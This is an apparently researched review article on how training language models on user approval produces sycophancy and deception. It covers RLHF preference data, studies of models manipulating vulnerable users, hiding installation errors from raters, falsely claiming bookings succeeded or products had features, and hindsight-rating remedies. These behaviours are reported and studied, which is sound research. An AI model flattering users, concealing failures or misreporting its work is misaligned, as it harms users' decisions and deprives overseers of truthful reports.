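The explanation is plausible because changes that seem harmless individually can together reverse the effect of training on sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the covariance between reward and sycophancy, which determines whether training increases or reduces sycophancy, is −0.10, and each of three changes adds 0.04. Training still reduces sycophancy with any one change (−0.06) or any two (−0.02), but increases it with all three (+0.02). OpenAI does test many small adjustments separately before combining them. It also evaluates the combined model, but in this case it had no test for sycophancy.

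In this episode, users' approval did not reveal a change that OpenAI considered harmful. The episode does not show whether users did worse at their tasks, because OpenAI reported no measurements of what they achieved with either version.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with deception or personality, even if users liked the model in an A/B test. In its first account, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but measuring it later allows more time for the effects of bad advice to appear.

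### Agreement in preference data

Researchers had suspected for years that human ratings encourage sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The model was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

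Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and crowdworkers also tended to favor truthful answers.

The researchers also tested whether a persuasive falsehood could be rated above a correction, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic reply to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

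These sycophantic replies were unusually hard to beat, because the researchers had used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts. On the other hand, the crowdworkers were judging replies to misconceptions that somebody else held. People who believed the misconception might have liked the sycophantic reply more.

Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to whether users liked the work. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so ratings can't have been the only cause.

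All these models date from 2023, and the analysis did not separate flattery from agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction. A language model grader labelled whether each user's claim was valid and scored how strongly each answer agreed with the claim. In a check against people's judgements of whether agreement was appropriate, the grader matched them in about 92% of cases. The table covers HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

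| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 55.3% of pairs if ties count as half, or 58.8% if ties are excluded. Under the earlier conversion, these figures correspond to a correlation of 0.17 to 0.27 between preference and agreement. Raising the reward by one standard deviation would therefore make answers about a fifth of a standard deviation more agreeable. This shift is small, but stronger optimisation would increase it.

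Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the preference was indeed stronger for valid factual claims (+14.5 points) than for invalid claims about morals or relationships (+3.4). In Chatbot Arena, the pattern was reversed, with +23.4 for invalid moral and interpersonal claims and +14.2 for valid factual ones. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers to the invalid moral claims (−2.3).

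The paper's conclusion is therefore too reassuring about Arena. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, much like people who click thumbs up in ChatGPT, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were acting as users. However, the answers being compared also differ in other ways, so some of Arena's large gap may come from voters preferring a better model that happened to be more agreeable.

The study tested two other sources of sycophancy. Across 14 models, inserting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This fits with OpenAI's observation about memory, although the researchers had written the questions to tempt models into agreeing with that particular user. A small model trained with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained with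 rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Still, replacing human raters with an automatic grader does not by itself remove the pressure to agree.

### Training directly on users' feedback

A chat assistant knows something about the user who rates it and can influence them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down. Other language models simulated the users, because training on real people's feedback would have been costly and ethically difficult.

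The researchers created four kinds of conversation in which harmful answers could earn good ratings:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems, as with a therapist | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
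| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had safety training and rarely showed them in most of the conversations.

In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The rest gave better ratings to responsible advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation included a description of the user, and the susceptible users seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The same thing happened when the descriptions differed in some way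 other than gullibility.

The formula for the ideal result of training reweights answers separately for each prompt, which helps explain why feedback from the other 98% of users did not protect this minority. Suppose encouragement gets a reward of +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. If the model can't tell them apart, the average reward for encouragement is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training suppresses it. If the prompt shows that the user is susceptible, encouragement gets +1 in that conversation, whatever other users think. Real training does not separate prompts so completely, but the experiment shows that it can come close enough for the model to single out a small group.

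Standard tests would have missed this. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as before on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. The researchers then added ordinary safety data, making it up to 75% of the training data. The model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, but its benchmark scores improved, so it would have looked safer than it was.

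Having another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model being trained stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study shows what training can do if such users exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. They argue that a small minority of such users is plausible, but describe the advice conversations as unrealistic. The experiments also relied mainly on thumbs ratings for training, whereas OpenAI combined them with several other signals. OpenAI didn't say in either of its accounts whether the withdrawn GPT-4o update treated vulnerable users differently.

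### Accurate assistants and satisfied users

Simulated users can't show how real people rate an assistant that disagrees with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. A system prompt told the "objective" persona to put accuracy first, correct the user directly and change its mind only for a good reason. A mildly sycophantic persona began by agreeing and raised any concerns gently. A strongly sycophantic persona never contradicted the user and backed down whenever the user objected. The default persona had no special instructions.

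The researchers first ran the personas on benchmarks. They then recruited 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the personas and another 198 to get feedback on emails from one. The table shows how each persona's ratings differed from the objective persona's on a five-point scale. These differences are adjusted for the topic and for participants' initial views, confidence and familiarity with it.

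| Measure | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Backed both sides of the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Respect for the user's view | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
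| Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The personas had about equal knowledge, as the first row shows. In the second test, the model answered a question and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The strongly sycophantic persona scored 8.7%, which shows little more than that the model followed its instructions to back down. The default persona's 59.6% is more informative because that persona wasn't told to give in. The model also took a survey about language research with two options per question, so matching the user's stated view 50% of the time would be neutral. The default persona's answers matched 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective persona and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one.

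The size of the difference depends on the kind of pressure. In another test, where a user merely questioned the first answer, the objective persona switched to a wrong answer 4.2% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic persona did so 15.4% of the time.

In the first user study, participants discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more, whether a four-day working week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They also trusted it about half a point less than the default.

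The default persona did not differ significantly from either sycophantic persona on these ratings. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point, but it found no sign that more flattery raised ratings. Users' ratings would therefore have given a developer starting from this default little reason to make the assistant more sycophantic, but a strong reason not to make it more like the objective persona.

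Naveed and Fain acknowledge that participants did not necessarily prefer wrong answers. The policy questions have no agreed answers, and these participants did not see the personas tested on facts. The researchers also instructed the objective persona to be direct, keep its answers short and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its manner rather than its independence. The researchers could separate the two by adding a warm persona that disagrees and a blunt one that agrees.

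About 37% of discussions changed the participant's stated opinion, and the rate did not differ significantly between personas. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the default. The overall difference between personas was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Losing some confidence about a contested policy may be good, even if it is unpleasant.

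In the writing study, participants drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of feedback on each email and made the revisions themselves. Participants who used the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably (p = 0.96).

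Approval therefore varied between personas without a measured change in task success. But the approval ratings and the writing results come from different groups of people, because participants in the writing study did not rate the assistant. The evidence does not show that anyone who liked an assistant more wrote equally well with it.

The writing study was also not very sensitive. After adjustment for the first drafts, the 95% interval for the objective persona's final score runs from 0.13 points below the default's to 0.18 above. The average improvement across all personas was only 0.30 points, so an advantage of more than half that size would fit the data. Almost two thirds of participants rated their English as advanced, which left many of them little to improve. All four personas also received extra instructions to identify problems in the drafts, which may have made the sycophantic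 ones more critical than usual. Everyone received AI feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of taking a second look at the draft.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the emails without knowing the persona or whether a draft was the first or last, which avoids some bias. However, nobody checked its grades against human examiners' grades. The personas also came from prompts, not from training on ratings, so the study shows how people respond to agreeable assistants but not how agreeable assistants become when trained on ratings.

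### Tasks where agreement changed the result

Agreement is most harmful when the user is wrong, because an assistant that always agrees is right only as often as the user. If an assistant would be right 85% of the time on its own, always agreeing with an expert who is right 90% of the time doesn't lower its accuracy, but always agreeing with a novice who is right 40% of the time lowers it by 45 percentage points. A customer who received the wrong headphones probably has few false beliefs for an assistant to endorse, but a beginner looking for a bug may have several.

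*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested beginners debugging machine-learning code. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant did poorly. It reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much. Most users said they had not noticed the sycophancy, so a developer probably would not have learned of it from their ratings.

Advice about personal conflicts is harder to score because no test can show which answer is right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared AI models' answers with a rough standard, the verdicts of a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the community had blamed the person asking, 11 AI models sided with that person 51% of the time on average.

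In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an AI response that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community's verdict. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

| Effect of the sycophantic assistant | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
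|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. These experiments provide better evidence of a conflict between approval and outcomes than the email study, because the same people rated the assistant and reported how it affected them. A developer choosing between the two assistants by rated quality would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise or make amends.

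Whether this was a worse outcome depends on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, the community had already blamed the person, so feeling in the right was a mistake by that standard. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have owed no apology. But participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the facts of the conflicts should have been similar in both groups. The assistants moved people's judgements in different directions for reasons unrelated to those facts. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone apologised.

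It is also unclear how much of the difference came from one assistant's agreement and how much from the other's disagreement. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that the absence of criticism may matter as much as the praise.

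Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm. People with the sycophantic assistant felt better after the conversations than people with the neutral one did, and found the conversations more helpful. But they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70).

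These scores compare two groups and do not show satisfaction falling over time in either. The difference is small, and satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others. People with the sycophantic assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. This narrower gap seems to matter, as it statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

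In a further study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The researchers gave all three assistants the same instructions about tone, so tone is a less likely explanation for the preference than in the study by Naveed and Fain. It could still have played a part, because the researchers then removed affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies, which may have made it seem colder.

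People who chose the sycophantic assistant more often said that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice. In an earlier experiment, 391 participants rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical information. If someone mainly wanted to feel understood, their choice was a good guide to what helped them. But a developer who records only the choice can't tell that person from someone who wanted to know whether ending a friendship was a mistake.

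Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that letting users choose an assistant's style will be enough to prevent these effects, since a majority picked the sycophantic style even after trying the alternatives. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it announced a choice of default personalities as one of its remedies.

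## Ratings given after the outcome is known

Users who can choose among personalities still judge an answer when they receive it. Another remedy is to collect hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing the results of following the answer. For example, a shopper would rate an adviser after unpacking the television instead of at the end of the chat. The argument for hindsight ratings starts from a theory of what training does when raters see only part of what happened.

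### Hidden errors and needless effort

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees an incomplete record of an AI system's work, such as a log file. The rater infers what probably happened and tends to prefer the record that suggests the better result. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so with enough data it trains the system to maximise the apparent value of its work instead of the true value.

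In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point to the user, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log doesn't show a failure. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point than a visible one, and the installation works half the time. A rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried the installation.

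A failure with a visible error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but a rater who sees no error in the log averages that with the harmless possibility, which is worth 1, and values the log at −2. Hiding the error therefore lowers the failure's actual value from −4 to −5 while raising the rater's estimate from −4 to −2.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
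| Installs the drivers and stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the behaviour in the last row. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent's work looks better than it would under the truly best behaviour, and the rater overestimates it more. The definition does not require intent on the agent's part. With these rewards, RLHF would select showing errors only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

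A suspicious rater causes a different problem, which the paper calls overjustification: the agent gives up real value so that the rater will not underestimate its work. In a second example, installing the Python package NumPy is worth 5 points if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. A success leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which annoys the user and subtracts 1 point. If the installation works half the time, a quiet attempt is worth 2 points on average, and an attempt with the long log is worth 1.5. But a rater who sees silence and thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy is installed will value a quiet attempt at −0.25 on average, so training favours the long log. A rater who thinks the chance is 90% values silence at 4.5, and the agent then gets the highest rating by not installing NumPy at all.

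Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, provided that the same events always produce the same record. For any behaviour,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value. The gap between apparent and true value therefore grows, so the overestimate must grow or the underestimate must shrink. The argument also applies to DPO.

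A developer who knew what raters believe when they see each log could correct for those beliefs. In a test with a simulated rater, this correction led the agent to choose the best action in three of four cases where standard RLHF had chosen badly. The agent still hid errors in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the developer cannot tell from the ratings how the user values each kind of success. Real raters' beliefs also differ from person to person, and nobody knows them exactly. Showing raters more of what happened seems more practical.

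### A shopping adviser trained with hindsight

Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it doesn't know what will happen if she follows it, and no log could contain that information. Her rating depends on a prediction, which the assistant can influence. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

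The main test was set in an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the cheapest one that has it. There are three options, each with a price and eight other features. The customer has to ask the assistant about them because only the assistant sees the full table, in which some features are listed as "not specified".

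The score for real benefit was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the customer needs an 8K screen and the two televisions that have one cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, consulting the assistants of two shops, deciding what to buy and saying which shop had served it better. In the ordinary condition, it judged the shops straight after the conversation. In the "partial hindsight" condition, it first learned whether its purchase had the required feature. In the "oracle hindsight" condition, it first received the full information. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model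 from 2023, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| RLHF with a reward model | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings achieved nearly perfect customer satisfaction, but customers' average outcome score was −0.71, below the 0 they would have scored by ignoring it and buying nothing. For the average to be that low, at least 71% of customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to claim that products had the required feature when they did not. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

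The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

### What human shoppers gained

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person was given one shopping task and one assistant. They chose which questions to ask and received answers the assistant had generated in advance. Participants rated their satisfaction after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

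| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The difference in the first row is about a third of its standard error. If a company had compared these assistants by asking customers at the end of the chat, it would have found them equally good, even though customers of one regretted their decisions almost three times as often as customers of the other.

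Training on immediate ratings also seems to have made those ratings less informative. When people used the hindsight-trained assistant, which told them the truth, their satisfaction before the outcome correlated with real benefit (p = 0.0005). There was no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). With 100 people per group, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and at most 0.07 in size.

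The experiment made it unusually easy to show the value of hindsight. Participants weren't spending their own money. The message before the second rating also told them almost exactly what the benefit score measures, whereas the owner of a real television learns about its picture, noise and faults over months.

The training data also contained no human ratings. To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten of its comparisons. The majority agreed with it on all ten, which is encouraging but compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. In this shop, a program could also have provided a verifiable reward by checking the assistant's claims against the product table. Hindsight would be more useful where no such table exists, but the outcome is also harder to simulate there.

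### When an imperfect simulation is enough

Suppose a simulator correctly reports whether a purchase met the customer's need 80% of the time, whatever the assistant said about it. If a satisfied rating counts as +1 and a disappointed one as −1, a good purchase averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a bad one −0.6. That gap of 1.2 is smaller than the gap of 2 that a perfectly accurate simulator would give, so the developer needs more ratings, but good advice still gets a higher average rating than bad advice. With immediate ratings, a convincing false claim can get +1 however bad the purchase turns out to be.

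If the simulator is right with probability a, the gap is 2(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 50%. The GPT-4o agent in the Planorama study matched people's results on about 60% of pairs of plans. A simulator with that accuracy would preserve a fifth of the true gap if its errors were random.

Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so the assistant cannot persuade the simulator to predict a good outcome. They argue that this removes any incentive for the assistant to distort the simulator's mistakes. That is true of what the assistant says about a product, but not of which product it recommends. If the simulator wrongly reports that every cheap television has an 8K screen, recommending cheap televisions will earn good ratings, and training will encourage the assistant to recommend them. An imperfect simulator is safe only if its errors don't systematically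 favour one kind of advice.

When the researchers used Llama-2-7B itself as the simulator, the trained assistant's real benefit was 0.12, down from 0.18 with the much larger model. This was an easy test, because the simulator only had to establish whether a listed product met a stated requirement. Predicting the consequences of advice to change careers would be far harder.

Even a rater who sees the true outcome can lack information she needs to judge the assistant. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $950 model and a $770 model had. The assistant trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, so the customer bought it. Hindsight would confirm that the racks adjust, and she would have no reason to complain about spending an extra $180. Lang and colleagues describe the same problem at an earlier stage. Here,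 the rater sees the result of her choice but not of the alternatives. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper model, but customers rarely get it outside a simulation.

An outcome can also arrive too late for the rating to include it. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, ignoring everything beyond N steps changes the difference in value between two ways of advising by at most

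γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, stopping after 10 steps can distort the difference by up to 3.1 points, out of a possible total of 10. Stopping after 30 steps reduces the maximum distortion to 0.4 points. The result assumes that the rater sees what really happened during those steps, so it does not cover a simulator's mistakes. A γ close to 1, which gives distant consequences more weight, requires a much longer wait.

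### Claims that stop tracking the truth

An assistant might make more false claims because it has become confused about the facts or because it has stopped reporting them. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses the shopping models to try to tell these apart. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

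For the cheapest of the three products in each scenario, the researchers varied the information given to the assistant about the feature the customer wanted. The product was listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or listed without that information. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B generated a claim that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
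|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually promised the feature regardless of what was in the table. The data support the conclusion that deception became common both when the truth was unknown and when it was known to be unfavourable. Liang and colleagues go further and conclude that RLHF increases deception substantially more when the truth is unknown. The increase in that case is slightly larger in percentage points (64 against 56), but false claims about missing features grew by a larger factor (5.8 against 4.0).

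To measure indifference directly, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about the same fact and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief. The index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An assistant that claims only what it believes scores near 0 on the index, as does a consistent liar, because the liar's claims still depend on its beliefs. An assistant that says yes regardless of what it believes scores near 1. Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90% chance of being true and the other half a 10% chance. If it asserts only the likely half, the index is 0. If its beliefs stay the same but it also asserts four fifths of the unlikely half, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.

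Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth rather than mistaken about it, because its beliefs stayed closer to the facts than its claims did. That seems plausible for a model with the product table in its prompt, but it is less clear whether the probability of one multiple-choice token counts as a belief.

The researchers also report that RLHF increased vaguer faults, such as true statements that mislead. People barely agreed on which answers had such faults (agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect), so the counts of false claims are firmer evidence. All these results come from small models trained on the immediate satisfaction of simulated customers, in a shop where a false promise was the easiest way to please them. A developer that also rewards accuracy, as OpenAI does, should see a smaller effect.

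### Cheaper ways to learn about outcomes

Planorama's outcome labels cost about $13 per pair of plans. At that price, labels for the 10,000 comparisons in *RLHS* would cost more than $130,000.

A developer could measure outcomes for only some cases. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive evaluations, in which the rater sees everything, with cheap partial ones. A random sample is better for finding out how far ratings can be trusted than a sample of cases where raters are unsure or disagree, which would miss the failures that look like successes. Measuring 400 pairs would cost roughly $5,300 at Planorama's prices, and an agreement of 55% would then be two standard errors above chance. The developer could then collect more outcomes for the kinds of task where agreement is poor.

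Hiring expert raters costs less than following users for weeks, and experts know what tends to go wrong. They help most when the answer contains evidence that a layperson would miss, such as an error in a proof. But like laypeople, they can't see errors that the agent has removed from the log.

Simulated users are even cheaper and can try thousands of answers without risk to anyone, but a developer has to check them against real people for each new kind of task. The check in *RLHS* is small, with only ten comparisons.

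Companies can also watch what users do next. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction with the previous answer. The study used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such an answer. The best detector had an average precision of about 33%, so roughly a third of the messages it flagged came from dissatisfied users, averaged over different thresholds. That is nearly twice the precision of flagging at random, but too low to judge a single answer reliably.

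The user's message may also have added little. The same small classifier scored 33.1% from the user's message and 32.0% from the assistant's answer alone, and this difference is well within the variation between test runs. Even a perfect detector would find only dissatisfaction the user already felt, and the shoppers with the wrong television were satisfied until they learned what they had bought.

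Longer-term measures, such as whether customers return a product or keep a subscription, give people time to regret a choice. But people also keep using products that do them little good, and those who stop rarely explain which answer made them stop.

The mnemonic study trained on real users' learning results, combined with their opinions, but used GPT-4 to judge the trained model's study aids. *RLHS* measured how real people fared but trained on simulated outcomes. None of the experiments discussed here trains one model on users' real results and another on their preferences, then compares how well new users do with each. Such a trial would need the same starting model and prompts for both, new users assigned at random, and a measure of success that neither model had trained on.

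### Limits of outcome signals

An outcome depends on the user as well as the answer. If 80% of people succeed with one answer and 75% with another, about 560 people would have to use each answer before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. Adjusting for users' skill reduces this number but requires several results from each person. When a conversation contains 20 replies, its final success or failure doesn't show which reply was responsible.

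Some results come too late to be useful. A student's exam may be months away, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Some requests have no agreed result. A novelist can say whether she likes a paragraph, but no later event shows whether she was right. Advice to end a friendship has consequences, but the person who takes it never learns how the friendship would have gone.

The assistant can also affect which outcomes are missing. In the *RLHS* shop, a customer who bought nothing got no further information. If a company judged its assistant only by how many buyers returned their purchases, the assistant could improve its record by discouraging anyone who might be hard to please from buying. The model Williams and colleagues trained similarly learned to talk users out of trips it could not book. A measured outcome can therefore be as easy to exploit as a rating if it covers only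 part of what the user wanted.

### Finished tasks and unmet requests

A user can also succeed at a task and still not get the help she asked for. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) scores the two outcomes separately. It tested 20 language models on 806 tasks in health, coding, maths, finance, customer service and travel, with other language models playing the users. Each simulated user had a private description of how they liked to be helped, which the assistant could learn only from the conversation. A language model then judged whether the assistant had met each need the user expressed, giving full, half or no credit.

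In coding, 4,594 conversations ended with a program that passed its tests and were also scored on how well the assistant met the user's needs. In 43.8% of them, the assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. The figure was 22.3% for a professional who wrote detailed requests and 66.7% for a user who wanted plain language. In one case, the program worked and the assistant's worked example reached the right number, but its explanation of a key step was wrong. That step was the only part the user was trying to understand, and a unit test would not have caught the error.

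These percentages make the shortfall look larger than it was, because a single half-met request was enough to include a conversation in the 43.8%. Most needs were met, and the needs score for coding averaged about 92 out of 100 across the 20 models.

Maths tutoring shows the conflict more clearly. Some simulated students asked for hints so that they could try the problem themselves, and others asked for a demonstration. The assistants' scores for giving the requested kind of help averaged 75.3 with students who wanted hints and 86.6 with those who wanted a demonstration, and all 20 models did better at demonstrating. The gap hardly changed when the researchers looked only at problems where every conversation reached a correct conclusion. In one conversation, the assistant set up the entire solution and left a student who had asked for hints with only the final calculation, yet it would have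 earned the full reward if the reward depended only on correct answers.

In customer service, users who doubted themselves had the highest task completion rate of any group (78.7) but by far the lowest needs score (37.1). They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their records, but it often resolved the case without checking.

Needs scores also have a weakness, because satisfying a request can make the help worse. In a finance case, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, withdrew a recommendation after the client objected without offering any new facts. Its score against the expert rubric fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it received full credit for all three of the client's needs. Of the 17 models that had first given the answer the experts preferred, 16 withdrew it after the objection. An assistant trained only to meet expressed needs could become sycophantic in this way.

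The scores come from simulated users and automatic judges. In five of the subjects, a model judged that the simulated users had kept to their descriptions in 95.7% of conversations, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the simulated users behave like humans. One model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did most of the grading. OpenAI models took the first four places for meeting needs, and Luna came fourth although it ranked 18th of 20 on task performance. Language models tend to favour their own output, so the comparison between companies is less trustworthy than the comparisons between users of the same models.

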